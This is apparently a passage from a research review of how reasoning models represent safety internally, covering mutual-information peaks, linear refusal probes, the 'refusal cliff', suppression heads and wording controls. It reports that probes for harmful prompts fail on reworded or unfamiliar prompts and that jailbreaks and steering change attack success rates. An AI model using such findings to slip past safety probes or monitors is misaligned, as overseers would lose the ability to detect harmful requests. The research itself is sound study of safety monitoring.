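Safe answers to risky questions tend to use similar words. They refuse or warn, mention the law, tell the user what to avoid and recommend a professional. The hidden state just before the model writes "Legal" may therefore resemble the state for a safe answer only because both are associated with this vocabulary. That would produce a peak in mutual information even if the model had not assessed the request.

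The binary example used earlier to explain HSIC illustrates the problem. With X = Y = (0, 0, 1, 1), the score was about 0.069 at σ = 1. Suppose X is a model's internal assessment of four requests as harmless (0) or harmful (1), and Y records whether the reference answer helps (0) or refuses (1). The score then looks like evidence that the model recognises harm. Now suppose X instead records whether the wording the model is about to write is neutral (0) or cautious (1), and Y records the same for the reference answer. The kernel matrices are the same, so the score is still about 0.069.

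The actual harmfulness of the requests can be unrelated to both X and Y, for example if it is Z = (0, 1, 0, 1). The second request is harmful, but its safe reference answer suggests an alternative in neutral words. The third is a harmless question about snowboarding, but its reference answer is full of warnings. HSIC between X and Y remains 0.069, while HSIC between X and Z is 0. The model's wording matches the references perfectly but contains no information about harm.

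The laboratory's own work supports the premise that safe answers converge. In another experiment, the researchers used separate models to score possible continuations while SafeWork-R1 was writing, and kept the best one at each step. This raised its safety score from 77.1 to 93.8, but its knowledge score only from 74.7 to 75.6. They explain the difference partly by the tendency of safe responses to converge on recognisable refusal patterns, which gives the scoring models a clear target. *Safety Instincts* (2025) expresses a similar idea as a formula for how a safety-trained model responds to a harmful query q:

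P(o | q) ≈ Σᵣ αᵣ P(o | r)

In this formula, o is the output, r indexes the refusal templates that the model learned in training, and αᵣ is the weight of template r. The paper treats the resulting confidence, which is higher for refusals than for harmful answers, as an internal safety signal. But if the formula is roughly right, the references for many harmful queries are variations on a few templates, so a hidden state that resembles one template can resemble all of those references.

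The Safety Verifier may strengthen this effect. When the laboratory's researchers read some conversations themselves, they found answers with harmful content that the verifier had not given high harm scores. They don't establish why. If cautious phrasing lowers the verifier's harm scores, the verifier will also have favoured cautious phrasing when it selected the references. The same verifier rewarded the reasoning model during training, which pushed the model towards the kind of answers that had been selected as references. The model's text would therefore probably become more like the references even if training changed only its wording.

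### The missing controls

Neither the main text of *SafeWork-R1* nor its appendix, which covers benchmark results for other models, includes any of the following controls.

| Missing control | Procedure | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe references | Redraw the curves against GPT-4o answers that the verifier rejected | Whether the peaks are specific to safe answers |
| Shuffled references | Use the safe answer to a different query | Whether the peaks depend on the request at hand |
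| References matched for wording | Compare safe and harmful answers that contain the same cautious words | Whether the peaks follow safety or vocabulary |
| Suppression of safety words | Block the peak words, and separately block equally common other words | Whether the words make the final answer safer |
| Peak counts | Report the number and height of peaks for each model, including on harmless requests | Whether the peaks exceed what noise produces, and whether training adds any |

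The researchers had already labelled GPT-4o's answers as safe or unsafe, so if any were unsafe, they could easily have added them as references. If the peaks disappeared with unsafe references, the result would be more interesting, but vocabulary could still explain it, because unsafe answers usually contain fewer words of caution.

Shuffling would also have been a useful check in the mathematics study, but it has a similar limitation. If a peak at "Legal" remained after shuffling, it could reflect either a general signal of danger or the general style of refusals.

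The most direct test of the vocabulary objection is to control for wording. Instructions for making a dangerous chemical can be full of caution ("Always wear gloves", "Avoid inhaling the fumes"), while a safe answer can simply be "I can't help with that." Shared vocabulary would be a poor explanation if the curves peaked against the plain refusal and stayed flat against the cautious but harmful instructions, and a good one if the pattern were reversed.

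The safety version has less support than the mathematics result it builds on, because only the original study included a suppression test and peak counts. A suppression test for safety words would have the same limits as the original, since models can find substitutes for blocked words and the test does not measure hidden states.

Another useful control would hold the word fixed and vary the context. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) does this for types of reasoning step, such as recall and deduction. For each pair of types, it compares hidden states only at frequent words that occur in both, mostly function words and connectives, so any difference is unlikely to come from the identity of the word alone. A safety version would compare "legal" in a trace about breaking into a network with "legal" in a trace about registering a company. In the last layer, the comparison would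 also need to match the next word, because the hidden state there determines it.

### The case for the laboratory's reading

The peaks seem to depend on content. In mathematics, the same method mostly found words such as "So", "Let" and "Hmm", whereas with safe references it found "Unauthorized" and "Legal". If the measure picked up only common words or sentence openings, the two lists should have been more alike.

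Even if the vocabulary explanation is correct, the words may still indicate an assessment. On this view, a model that writes "unauthorized" in the right place must have computed, in some form, that the user lacks permission for something in the request, and the shared vocabulary makes that assessment visible in the output. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the model using the word in the right places and not in the wrong ones. Anyone can check that by reading the traces, without measuring mutual information, but the laboratory doesn't report how often the peak words appear in response to harmless requests.

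The behavioural results are stronger evidence that training changed more than style. The table gives safety rates, in per cent, before and after the laboratory's training.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Safety on combined image and text prompts | 50.1 → 88.3 | 70.4 → 92.0 |
| SIUO | Safe inputs that can lead to unsafe outputs | 30.8 → 84.2 | 38.2 → 90.5 |
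| MSSBench | A mixture of safe and unsafe situations | 51.7 → 65.1 | 53.8 → 74.8 |
| XSTest-Safe | Willingness to answer harmless prompts | 96.8 → 98.8 | 91.2 → 99.2 |

The laboratory reports the 7B model's gain on MSSBench as 23.4 points, but the two scores differ by 13.4. The 72B model gained an average of 25.8 points across the four benchmarks. Its share of harmless responses to multi-turn attempts to talk it out of its safety training also rose from 60.6% to 90.2%, although the Safety Verifier, which can make mistakes, judged those responses.

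The result on SIUO ("Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output") best supports the laboratory's interpretation, because the danger in this benchmark often arises only when the text is combined with the image. A model that had only learned to write "illegal" after alarming words would have few such words to react to. The XSTest result also shows that the models did not improve by refusing everything.

A model could still do well on both by answering and adding a warning, because the XSTest scoring penalises only unsafe answers and full refusals. Indiscriminate warnings should help less on MSSBench, which mixes safe and unsafe situations, and the 7B model gained less there than on the other two tests that involve risk. This pattern could reflect a mix of better assessment and a more cautious style.

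Even if the model's assessment really improved, that would not show that the improvement happens at the peaks. The researchers don't report whether traces with more or higher peaks end in safer answers, which would be the simplest way to connect the two findings. They do report that the model trained for efficient reasoning scored higher on safety and value benchmarks than its counterpart, and that its peak words were more cautious, but the two models may differ in many other ways. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that short or template-based reasoning can make models about as safe as long reasoning does. A model trained on a template might assess the request while reading the prompt and then fill in a standard text.

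### Later uses of the method

As of October 2026, there is no known published replication of Safety MI Peaks. Yauw and colleagues reused the underlying method only with correct answers, not safe ones.

The closest later use comes from the same laboratory. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a toolkit for testing the safety of language models and diagnosing the causes of failures. Qian, Liu and Shao also worked on it. One of its four diagnostic tools is MI-Peaks, but the description of MI-Peaks mentions only information about the correct answer. MI-Peaks produces a curve for visual inspection, whereas the other three tools produce numerical scores. Zhang and colleagues left MI-Peaks disabled in their own experiments and don't explain why. Most of the models they diagnosed were not reasoning models, so a tool for analysing reasoning traces may not have suited them.

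## Linear probes for harmfulness and refusal along the reasoning trace

A linear probe is trained on contrasting cases, such as requests that a model refused and requests that it answered, whereas the SafeWork-R1 experiment used only safe reference answers. The probe therefore tests directly for a difference between the two kinds of case. Several research groups have used probes or similar measures to find where in the prompt and the reasoning trace the hidden states carry safety information. This information is often easiest to detect at positions without a safety-related token.

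### How researchers train and check a probe

The usual probe is a logistic regression:

P(refusal | h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w holds the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the probability is high for refused requests and low for answered ones.

A hidden state in a model with 8 billion parameters has about 4,000 entries, so a probe trained on a few hundred examples can fit those examples perfectly by coincidence. Researchers therefore score the probe on examples it has not seen. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. They can also make a coincidental fit less likely by penalising large weights or by reducing each state to the directions along which the states vary most.

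Accuracy is misleading when one outcome is rare. If a model complies with 87% of harmful prompts, a probe that always predicts compliance is right 87% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on compliances. This probe gets 0% of refusals and 100% of compliances right, so its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

If a probe's refused examples are all harmful and its answered examples are all harmless, the probe may learn to detect either refusal or harmful topics, and researchers can't tell which from its accuracy. A probe trained at one point in the text may also respond to something different at another point.

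### The first token of the trace

In the most extensive probe experiment, Ri and colleagues predicted refusal from the first token of the trace. They had four open-weight reasoning models answer 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless ones, once each. Of the harmful prompts, 2,000 were jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The harmless prompts came from benchmarks designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, often with alarming words. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if at least three of four automatic classifiers labeled it as one.

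The probe used the last-layer hidden state, reduced to 100 directions. When harmful and harmless prompts were scored separately, its AUROC ranged from 0.840 to 0.948 and its balanced accuracy from 0.763 to 0.878. The table gives the AUROC on all prompts together, both for this probe and for a control probe given only the first word of the trace. It also shows how often each model complied with harmful prompts (attack success rate, or ASR) and refused harmless ones (over-refusal rate, or ORR).

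| Model | ASR | ORR | AUROC, hidden state | AUROC, first word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.971 | 0.499 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 0.949 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.939 | 0.601 |

The scores within each set of prompts are more informative than the combined scores, because a probe can raise its combined score by telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Among harmful prompts alone, it has to separate those that this model refuses from those that it answers.

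A probe could still take a shortcut by recognising which benchmark a prompt comes from. GPT-OSS-20B complied with 23% of the jailbreaks but with 45% of the prompts from the other harmful benchmark, on national security and public safety. At these rates, guessing from the benchmark alone would give an AUROC of about 0.59 on the harmful prompts. It would give about 0.67 on the three harmless benchmarks with reported refusal rates. The probe scored much higher, so it must have used more than the source of the prompts.

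Ri and colleagues correctly take the near-chance scores of the first-word probe as proof that the signal is not an artefact of the generated word, but this rules out very little because the first word hardly varies. For Olmo-3-7B-Think, this control scored exactly 0.500 with no spread across resamples, as expected if practically every trace began with the same word.

The vocabulary of the prompt is a more serious rival explanation. When the model starts its trace, it can already attend to every word of the request. Some of those words, and the stock phrases of role-play jailbreaks, may predict refusal on their own. A classifier trained on word counts from the prompts would show how well vocabulary alone predicts refusal, but neither the paper nor its appendix includes one.

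Even if such a classifier matched the probe, the model's hidden state could still contain a real, if crude, assessment, because the model itself may refuse based on particular words.

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) compares hidden states with the text of the reasoning trace rather than the prompt. A linear probe on the trace's hidden states predicted the safety of the final answer better than every text-based method tested. It needed as few as 100 training examples. GPT-4.1 struggled with the same task, and human readers took longer and did worse. This is evidence that the hidden states contain information that GPT-4.1 and the human readers missed. The strictest comparison would be with a text classifier trained on the same examples, because the probe learns how similar traces tend to end, while a person may judge a trace by what its words mean.

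### From the prompt into the trace

The information is available before the trace begins. Ri and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of 20 evenly spaced positions from the start of the user's request to the end of the input. In all four models, the probes' scores stayed low over most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end. A late rise is partly inevitable, because a hidden state halfway through the prompt cannot reflect later words. But it is also consistent with the model assessing the request while processing it, before writing any safety-related token.

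*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that subtle differences in the opening sentence of the trace can fully determine whether a model refuses, at least in models trained on another model's traces. Most of that sentence comes after the first token, and its words are chosen partly at random. The hidden state at the first token can therefore at best indicate how likely a refusal is in these models.

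At first sight, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, report the opposite of a clear early signal. They compared three DeepSeek reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. They did not train a probe to predict outcomes. They measured how far the hidden states point along a fixed set of "refusal vectors", one for each layer:

Sₜ = (1/L) Σₗ hₗ,ₜ · vₗ

L is the number of layers, hₗ,ₜ is the hidden state in layer l at token t, and vₗ is that layer's refusal vector. Sₜ was similar in the chat and reasoning models while they processed a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, it stayed high in the chat models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models, a drop the researchers call Onset Refusal Collapse.

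They measured the effect as how much the gap between the two models' values of Sₜ widened at the first generated token, divided by the average size of the values involved. Over 100 harmful prompts per pair, this averaged 189% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 100% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but only 20% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The effect differs widely even among models from the same developer.

The drop may largely reflect how the models begin their text. To build the vectors, Yang and colleagues looked for the parts of the chat model that influence whether its first word is "Sure" or "I", as in "I'm sorry". They then switched those parts off and recorded how the hidden states changed. The vectors may therefore encode the opening of a typical chat refusal, whereas the vast majority of the reasoning models' responses began with words like "Okay" or "Alright", including many that ended in refusal.

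Two further observations support this reading. R1-Distill-Llama-8B also showed a noticeable drop on harmless prompts, although R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed comparatively stable. When the researchers converted the hidden states in successive layers into word predictions, "Okay" and "Alright" rose towards the top of the predictions in the deep layers whether or not the model eventually refused.

A probe trained on outcomes can succeed at a token where the average value of Sₜ collapses. Even if Sₜ drops for all requests, the states for requests that the model will refuse can still differ from the others. Ri and colleagues found that refused and answered requests were well separated at the start of the trace even in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model with the largest collapse.

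The refusal vectors influence behaviour. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, adding them to the hidden states of R1-Distill-Llama-8B reduced its attack success rate (ASR) from 45% to 21%, and subtracting them raised it to 75%. Intervening only at the start of the trace is also effective. On another benchmark, StrongREJECT, adding the vectors only at the first generated token cut the same model's ASR from 37% to 7%, and making the model begin with the word "Safety" instead cut it to 4%. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the ASR fell from 49% to 15% with the vectors and to 20% with the word.

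Yang and colleagues conclude that the collapse is an important contributing cause of unsafe answers. The word experiment supports a weaker claim, because once "Safety" is in the text, every later step depends on it, whatever Sₜ would have been. Longer openings didn't consistently help either. The rates with "Let's think about safety first." were 11% and 25%, both higher than with the single word.

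They then trained an artificial token with no English equivalent and placed it at the end of the prompt, just before the trace. It reduced the ASR on StrongREJECT to 2% for the Llama-based model and 5% for the smaller Qwen-based one. The same kind of token at the beginning of the prompt had no such benefit. For the Qwen-based model, however, the rate of wrong decisions on XSTest, which measures over-refusal, rose from 13% to 37%. Part of the safety gain may therefore come from refusing more often in general.

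### The middle of the trace

To follow the signal through the trace, Ri and colleagues divided each trace into 100 evenly spaced positions and calculated a Fisher ratio at each one:

J(t) = ‖μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)‖² / tr Σ_W(t)

The vector μ_R(t) is the average hidden state at position t over all traces that end in refusal, and μ_C(t) is the average over those that end in compliance. The denominator sums the variation in hidden states within each group. J(t) was high at the first token, fell through the body of the trace and rose again at the end. All four models showed this U-shape, as did five others, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and two DeepSeek models.

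It would be easy to conclude that the models lose track of the refusal decision in the middle, but the formula allows another explanation. The researchers first rescaled every coordinate to have a variance of 1. If the two groups are equally large, the ratio then simplifies to

J = 2η / (1 − η)

where η is the share of the total variance that comes from the difference between the groups. J can therefore fall because the groups move closer together or because the states vary more for other reasons.

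In a hypothetical example, the difference between the groups contributes 1 unit of variance at the first token and everything else contributes 4, so η is 1/5 and J is 0.5. In the middle of the trace, the difference still contributes 1 unit but everything else contributes 19, so η is 1/20 and J is about 0.11. J has fallen by almost four-fifths, although the group averages are the same distance apart.

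Such an increase in other variation is likely. Nearly all traces start with the same word, so their hidden states there are similar. Halfway through, one trace may be at "the", another at "chemical" and a third at a comma, and their last-layer states differ accordingly. A probe might still separate the groups well if most of this variation lies in directions it can ignore. Ri and colleagues report probe scores for the prompt and the first token, but not for the middle of the trace.

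Most safety-related tokens occur in this middle part, but evenly spaced positions mostly fall on other words, so the low values there don't show that the hidden states at safety-related tokens are uninformative. The values may rise at the end because the model has usually written what it will do by then, and the hidden states could encode the outcome simply by encoding that text.

### The refusal cliff

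Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to produce a "refusal score" between 0 and 1 and applied it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning trace. In poorly aligned models (those that comply with many harmful requests), the score on harmful prompts gradually rose to a plateau and then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, which are part of a fixed template marking the end of the reasoning. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. The researchers interpret the plateau as recognition of harm and an intention to refuse, which the model then suppresses.

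The training data make that interpretation uncertain. The refusals were responses to harmful requests from AdvBench, while the other examples were harmless questions with ordinary answers. The probe reached over 95% accuracy on new examples and did well on JailbreakBench, but it could have done so by detecting harmful topics, refusals or both.

The probe may respond to different things at the plateau and at the cliff. Yin and colleagues trained it on the last-layer state at the final token before the answer. That state determines the answer's first word, so the probe could succeed there by detecting that the model is about to write something like "I'm sorry". A low score at the cliff would then mean only that the model is about to begin an ordinary answer. Earlier in the trace, the model is not about to start an answer, so a high score there must come from something else, possibly the subject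 of the text or its cautious wording.

The plateau was about as high in poorly aligned models as in well-aligned ones from the same family, so it does not distinguish models that refuse from models that comply. It is therefore better evidence that the hidden states register a harmful request than that they contain an intention to refuse. It would be useful to test the probe on harmless traces about dangerous subjects, such as a history of chemical weapons. If the plateau also appeared there, the probe would be detecting the topic rather than harmfulness.

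The cliff and the U-shaped Fisher curve may reflect the same event. Suppose the score rises towards the end of the trace for requests the model will refuse and falls for those it will answer. This separates the two groups and raises the Fisher ratio. If the model answers most harmful requests, the average score falls, which looks like a cliff.

Yin and colleagues looked for the cause of the drop among the model's attention heads. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head brings in information from other positions in its own way. They isolated what a single head adds to the hidden state at the cliff, Δh, and scored it with the probe's weights, s = w·Δh + b. Most heads made little difference, but a small fraction, which they call Refusal Suppression Heads, lowered the score considerably.

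They then set the output of these heads to zero. At a threshold of 3%, the ASR fell below 10%. At a threshold of 10%, the refusal score more than doubled. This increase was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had chosen the heads for lowering the score. The fall in ASR is stronger evidence because it is based on the model's actual answers. The experiment supports the claim that these heads help the model comply.

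It is weaker evidence that the heads suppress an existing intention to refuse. Removing heads can also damage a model's general abilities, and a garbled answer doesn't count as harmful. The researchers rescaled the outputs to prevent this damage and used only the lower thresholds when generating answers, because removing many heads could make the text incoherent. They do not describe a comparison with randomly chosen heads or report whether the altered models refused more harmless requests.

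Another experiment shortened the reasoning and made the model answer at once. The cliff became smaller and the model refused more often. Something in the later reasoning therefore seems to favour compliance. It could be the text itself, such as a plan for the answer, or a separate mechanism.

The researchers also used the size of the drop to select training data. Fine-tuning two DeepSeek models on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000, lowered their ASR on JailbreakBench from 32.0% and 31.2% to 5.0% and 3.0%. With all the data, the rates were 2.5% and 1.0%. They see this as a sign that the models already recognise harm and need only a small correction. The results table has no row for 700 randomly chosen examples, so it doesn't show how much the selection contributed.

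### Clusters of safe, unsafe and "rethink" traces

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, also examined the end of the trace, but without a probe. They plotted the hidden state of the final reasoning token in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Traces labeled "safe" and "unsafe" formed clearly separate groups. "Rethink" traces, which are not clearly harmful but call for reconsideration, lay mostly near the boundary.

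Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variation without using the labels, whereas a probe uses them to find any direction that distinguishes the groups. Since safe and unsafe traces separated along the directions of greatest variation, safety, or something closely related to it, accounts for a good deal of the difference between final hidden states.

It is still unclear what the grouping of hidden states reflects. A model labeled its own traces, and Llama Guard, a classifier that reads text, checked the labels. The labels therefore describe the content of the text, and safe and unsafe traces probably also differ in vocabulary, tone and length. A "rethink" trace might lie between the groups because the model is undecided, or because its text contains both cautious and harmful passages. Distinguishing these explanations would require plots of the hidden states for traces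 with matched wording.

Luo and colleagues then used this geometry for training. One part of their method makes the representation of a trace similar to that of its paraphrase, or of a copy with some tokens missing, so that the result depends less on surface wording. This is a sensible precaution, but it changes the representations instead of testing how much the original ones depended on wording.

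### Template tokens in the middle of an answer

These studies use positions that the model reaches anyway. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) adds new ones. The software that runs a chat model surrounds each message with fixed marker tokens. One group of them, the assistant header, marks the start of the model's turn, and none of these tokens has a meaning related to safety. The researchers inserted the header in the middle of an answer and trained a linear probe on the hidden state there.

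The training data consisted of 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations. The researchers took a hidden state every 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens, which gave 600,000 examples. The probe distinguished harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy at the inserted header, but its accuracy was consistently lower at the last ordinary token of the answer. Most of the models were chat models, but the set included R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and gpt-oss, which reason before answering.

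In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, plots of the hidden states showed little separation between harmful and harmless answers immediately after the prompt. As the answer grew longer, the two groups moved further apart at the inserted header but became more mixed at the last ordinary token. The growing separation at the header doesn't necessarily reflect a growing intention to refuse, because the labels concern the harmfulness of the answer, and a longer harmful answer gives the model more harmful text to process.

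A classifier that reads the same text can detect most of this harm too. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer as if the model had written them. Across four benchmarks, the probe flagged between 99.7% and 100% of these answers, and IBM's text classifier, Granite Guardian, flagged between 95.6% and 99.6%. The hidden states therefore added little to what could be detected from the text.

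The probe seems to use more than alarming words. A detector of trigger words should do badly on XSTest, which contains harmless questions with sensitive vocabulary. The probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of the cases, compared with 8.6% for Granite Guardian and 1.3% for Llama Guard.

When the researchers inserted the header and let the models continue, well-aligned ones usually changed course and refused. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did so less reliably, yet the probe still identified close to 100% of its harmful continuations. Harmfulness was decodable from its hidden states even when the model didn't refuse.

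### Why the signal is clear away from safety words

Probes do well at the end of the prompt, the first token of the trace, the template at the end of the reasoning and the inserted header, none of which contains a safety-related token. Part of the reason is probably technical. At most of these places, the token is the same or nearly the same in every example, so its identity adds little or no variation. At an arbitrary point in the trace, much of the hidden state depends on the current word and the next one, which is noise for the probe.

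However, a constant token is not enough to produce a strong signal. Zhang and colleagues also inserted a line break, which is as constant as the header, and found a much weaker signal there. The header differs because models learn in training to begin their refusals directly after it. The model also has to settle on what kind of text comes next at the start of the trace and at the end of the reasoning. One would expect its hidden states at such points to contain information about the request, whatever words it later uses to describe its reasons.

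These results count against the idea that a model encodes safety mainly at words like "legal" and "unauthorized", but they do not show that the hidden states at those words are uninformative. None of these experiments compares a probe at "illegal" with a probe at the neighbouring words, or with a probe at the same word in harmless traces. Probing at a fixed token, such as an inserted header, removes the current word as a cue but not the words before it. Through attention, the hidden state at the header could still reflect little more than how many alarming words the model has already processed.

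## Controls for wording: n-gram baselines, inserted words and paraphrases

Researchers can control for the influence of the surrounding words in three ways. A text-only baseline is a classifier that receives the same text as the model but not the model's hidden states. An insertion test adds suspected cue words to text that lacks the property being measured and checks whether the measurement rises anyway. A paraphrase test rewrites text that has the property so that the cue words disappear, and checks whether the measurement falls.

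For example, a paraphrase test might replace "this could be illegal" with "the neighbour never agreed to this" in the trace about the neighbour's wireless network. A probe for harmfulness should still give the trace a high score.

Probes trained on common safety datasets and SAE features chosen to represent reasoning have both done badly under controls for wording. Probes trained on closely matched requests give more encouraging results.

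### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, not because the hidden states encode the property it predicts. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained the same probes on a control task, in which each word has a randomly chosen label that it keeps in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label.

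Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task's random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network was about as accurate as the linear probe on parts of speech, but it could have achieved much of that accuracy by memorising words.

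Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task, unlike real language, gives a word the same label in every sentence, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence.

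*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to reasoning traces. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a trace into another run recovers the correct answer. Patching succeeds more often at early positions, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The same check would be useful for refusal probes, because the signal they measure also varies along the trace.

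However, control tasks can't rule out lexical cues. A lexical cue is a real link between a word and the property, and random labels break that link. A probe that only detects the word "illegal" may therefore predict refusal well and random labels badly, which would make it highly selective.

### Probes for malicious prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) applied several controls for wording to probes that separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. They used seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, trained on the last-layer hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

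The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets they had been trained on, but they missed most of the harmful prompts in other datasets. A probe for Llama-3.1-70B, trained with harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from ForbiddenQuestions, identified only 0.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. Across all models and both training sets, the probes identified between 0% and 43.4% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench. They still classified 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly correctly, so their main error was to label unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless.

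Random guessing would have caught half of the harmful prompts, so the probes must have learned something misleading. They may have learned the form of the request. Alpaca consists of instructions, ForbiddenQuestions of questions, and AdvBench mostly of commands. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would group AdvBench with Alpaca.

Wang and colleagues then tested how far vocabulary alone could go. They trained Naive Bayes classifiers on n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For single words, the classifier computes

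score = log [P(malicious) / P(harmless)] + Σ_w n_w · log [P(w | malicious) / P(w | harmless)]

where n_w is the number of times word w occurs in the prompt. If "hack" makes up 1 in 500 words of the malicious training prompts and 1 in 50,000 words of the harmless ones, each occurrence multiplies the odds of malice by 100. The classifier has no access to the language model and ignores the order of the words it counts. Its accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 1.00, and exceeded 0.95 for most pairs of datasets.

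This shows that words are enough to predict the labels in these datasets, but not that the probes use the same words, because two classifiers can agree for different reasons. To find out what the probes respond to, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful terms in the malicious prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe for harmfulness should label these cleaned prompts harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that the probes classified correctly, with Alpaca as the harmless training set.

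| Model | Dataset | Original (harmful) | Cleaned (harmless) | Cleaned and paraphrased (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

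The probes flagged roughly three-quarters of the cleaned, harmless prompts as malicious, apparently because they were phrased like the malicious ones. Paraphrasing removed most of these false alarms. Wang and colleagues call this shared phrasing an instructional pattern. They found a second cue, trigger words, by testing the probes on the safe prompts in XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them.

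The study paraphrased only harmless prompts, so it doesn't directly test whether harmful prompts escape detection when reworded. The failures on unfamiliar datasets suggest that many would.

Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little more than look up and begin to combine word vectors, already reached 94% to 98% on familiar data. Probes on base models, which had no safety training, did about as well on familiar data as probes on the corresponding chat models, and failed about as badly on AdvBench. A probe can therefore score high on these datasets without deep processing or safety training in the model.

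### What a failed probe shows

Wang and colleagues conclude that their probes learned superficial patterns, and the results on edited prompts support this well. Their claim that the problem is inherent to probing is harder to defend, because format and harmfulness nearly always coincide in their training data, so a probe can rely on format and lose little accuracy. The obvious next test, which they don't report, is to add cleaned prompts to the training data as harmless examples. If a new probe could then separate them from the originals, the hidden states must already have contained the distinction.

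They plotted the hidden states with principal component analysis, and the cleaned prompts lay close to the malicious originals. But if phrasing accounts for most of the variation, a smaller difference related to harm would be hard to see in such a plot.

The researchers distinguish the probes from the models. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time without any training on the datasets, so they probably did not rely on quirks of one dataset's format. They could still have relied on trigger words, because the test left out the cleaned prompts and XSTest and used only ordinary datasets on which word counts also do well.

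Other results suggest that better training data can reduce a probe's dependence on trigger words. The probe from *Any-Depth Alignment*, which was trained on a much larger dataset, rarely raised false alarms on XSTest.

### Requests that share most of their words

Another solution is to build the control into the data. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, note that the label can be predicted from the words alone in many public safety datasets. They built six datasets from minimal pairs, which share all their text except the part that determines the label. In one pair, both versions begin "tell me which printer turns out passable" and end "notes at home", but the harmful version has "twenty pound" before "notes" and the harmless one has "stage money". When a word kept appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless versions, they used it in the opposite version in later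 pairs.

Their jailbreak dataset is particularly relevant to safety words. Both requests in a pair appear inside the same jailbreak text, and both conversations end with the same refusal, "I can't help with that," so the wording of the refusal can't be used to tell which request was harmful. In about a fifth of cases, a code such as rot13 also disguises the request, so the decisive words don't appear in plain text.

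Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models, with between 32 and one million labelled examples. Probe error, defined as 1 − AUROC, fell as a power law in model size. For true and false statements, the fitted law for the Qwen2.5 family was

E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of model size multiplies the error by about 0.86. With a million labels, it fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest. Error on the harm, jailbreak and prompt-injection datasets also followed a power law, with different constants.

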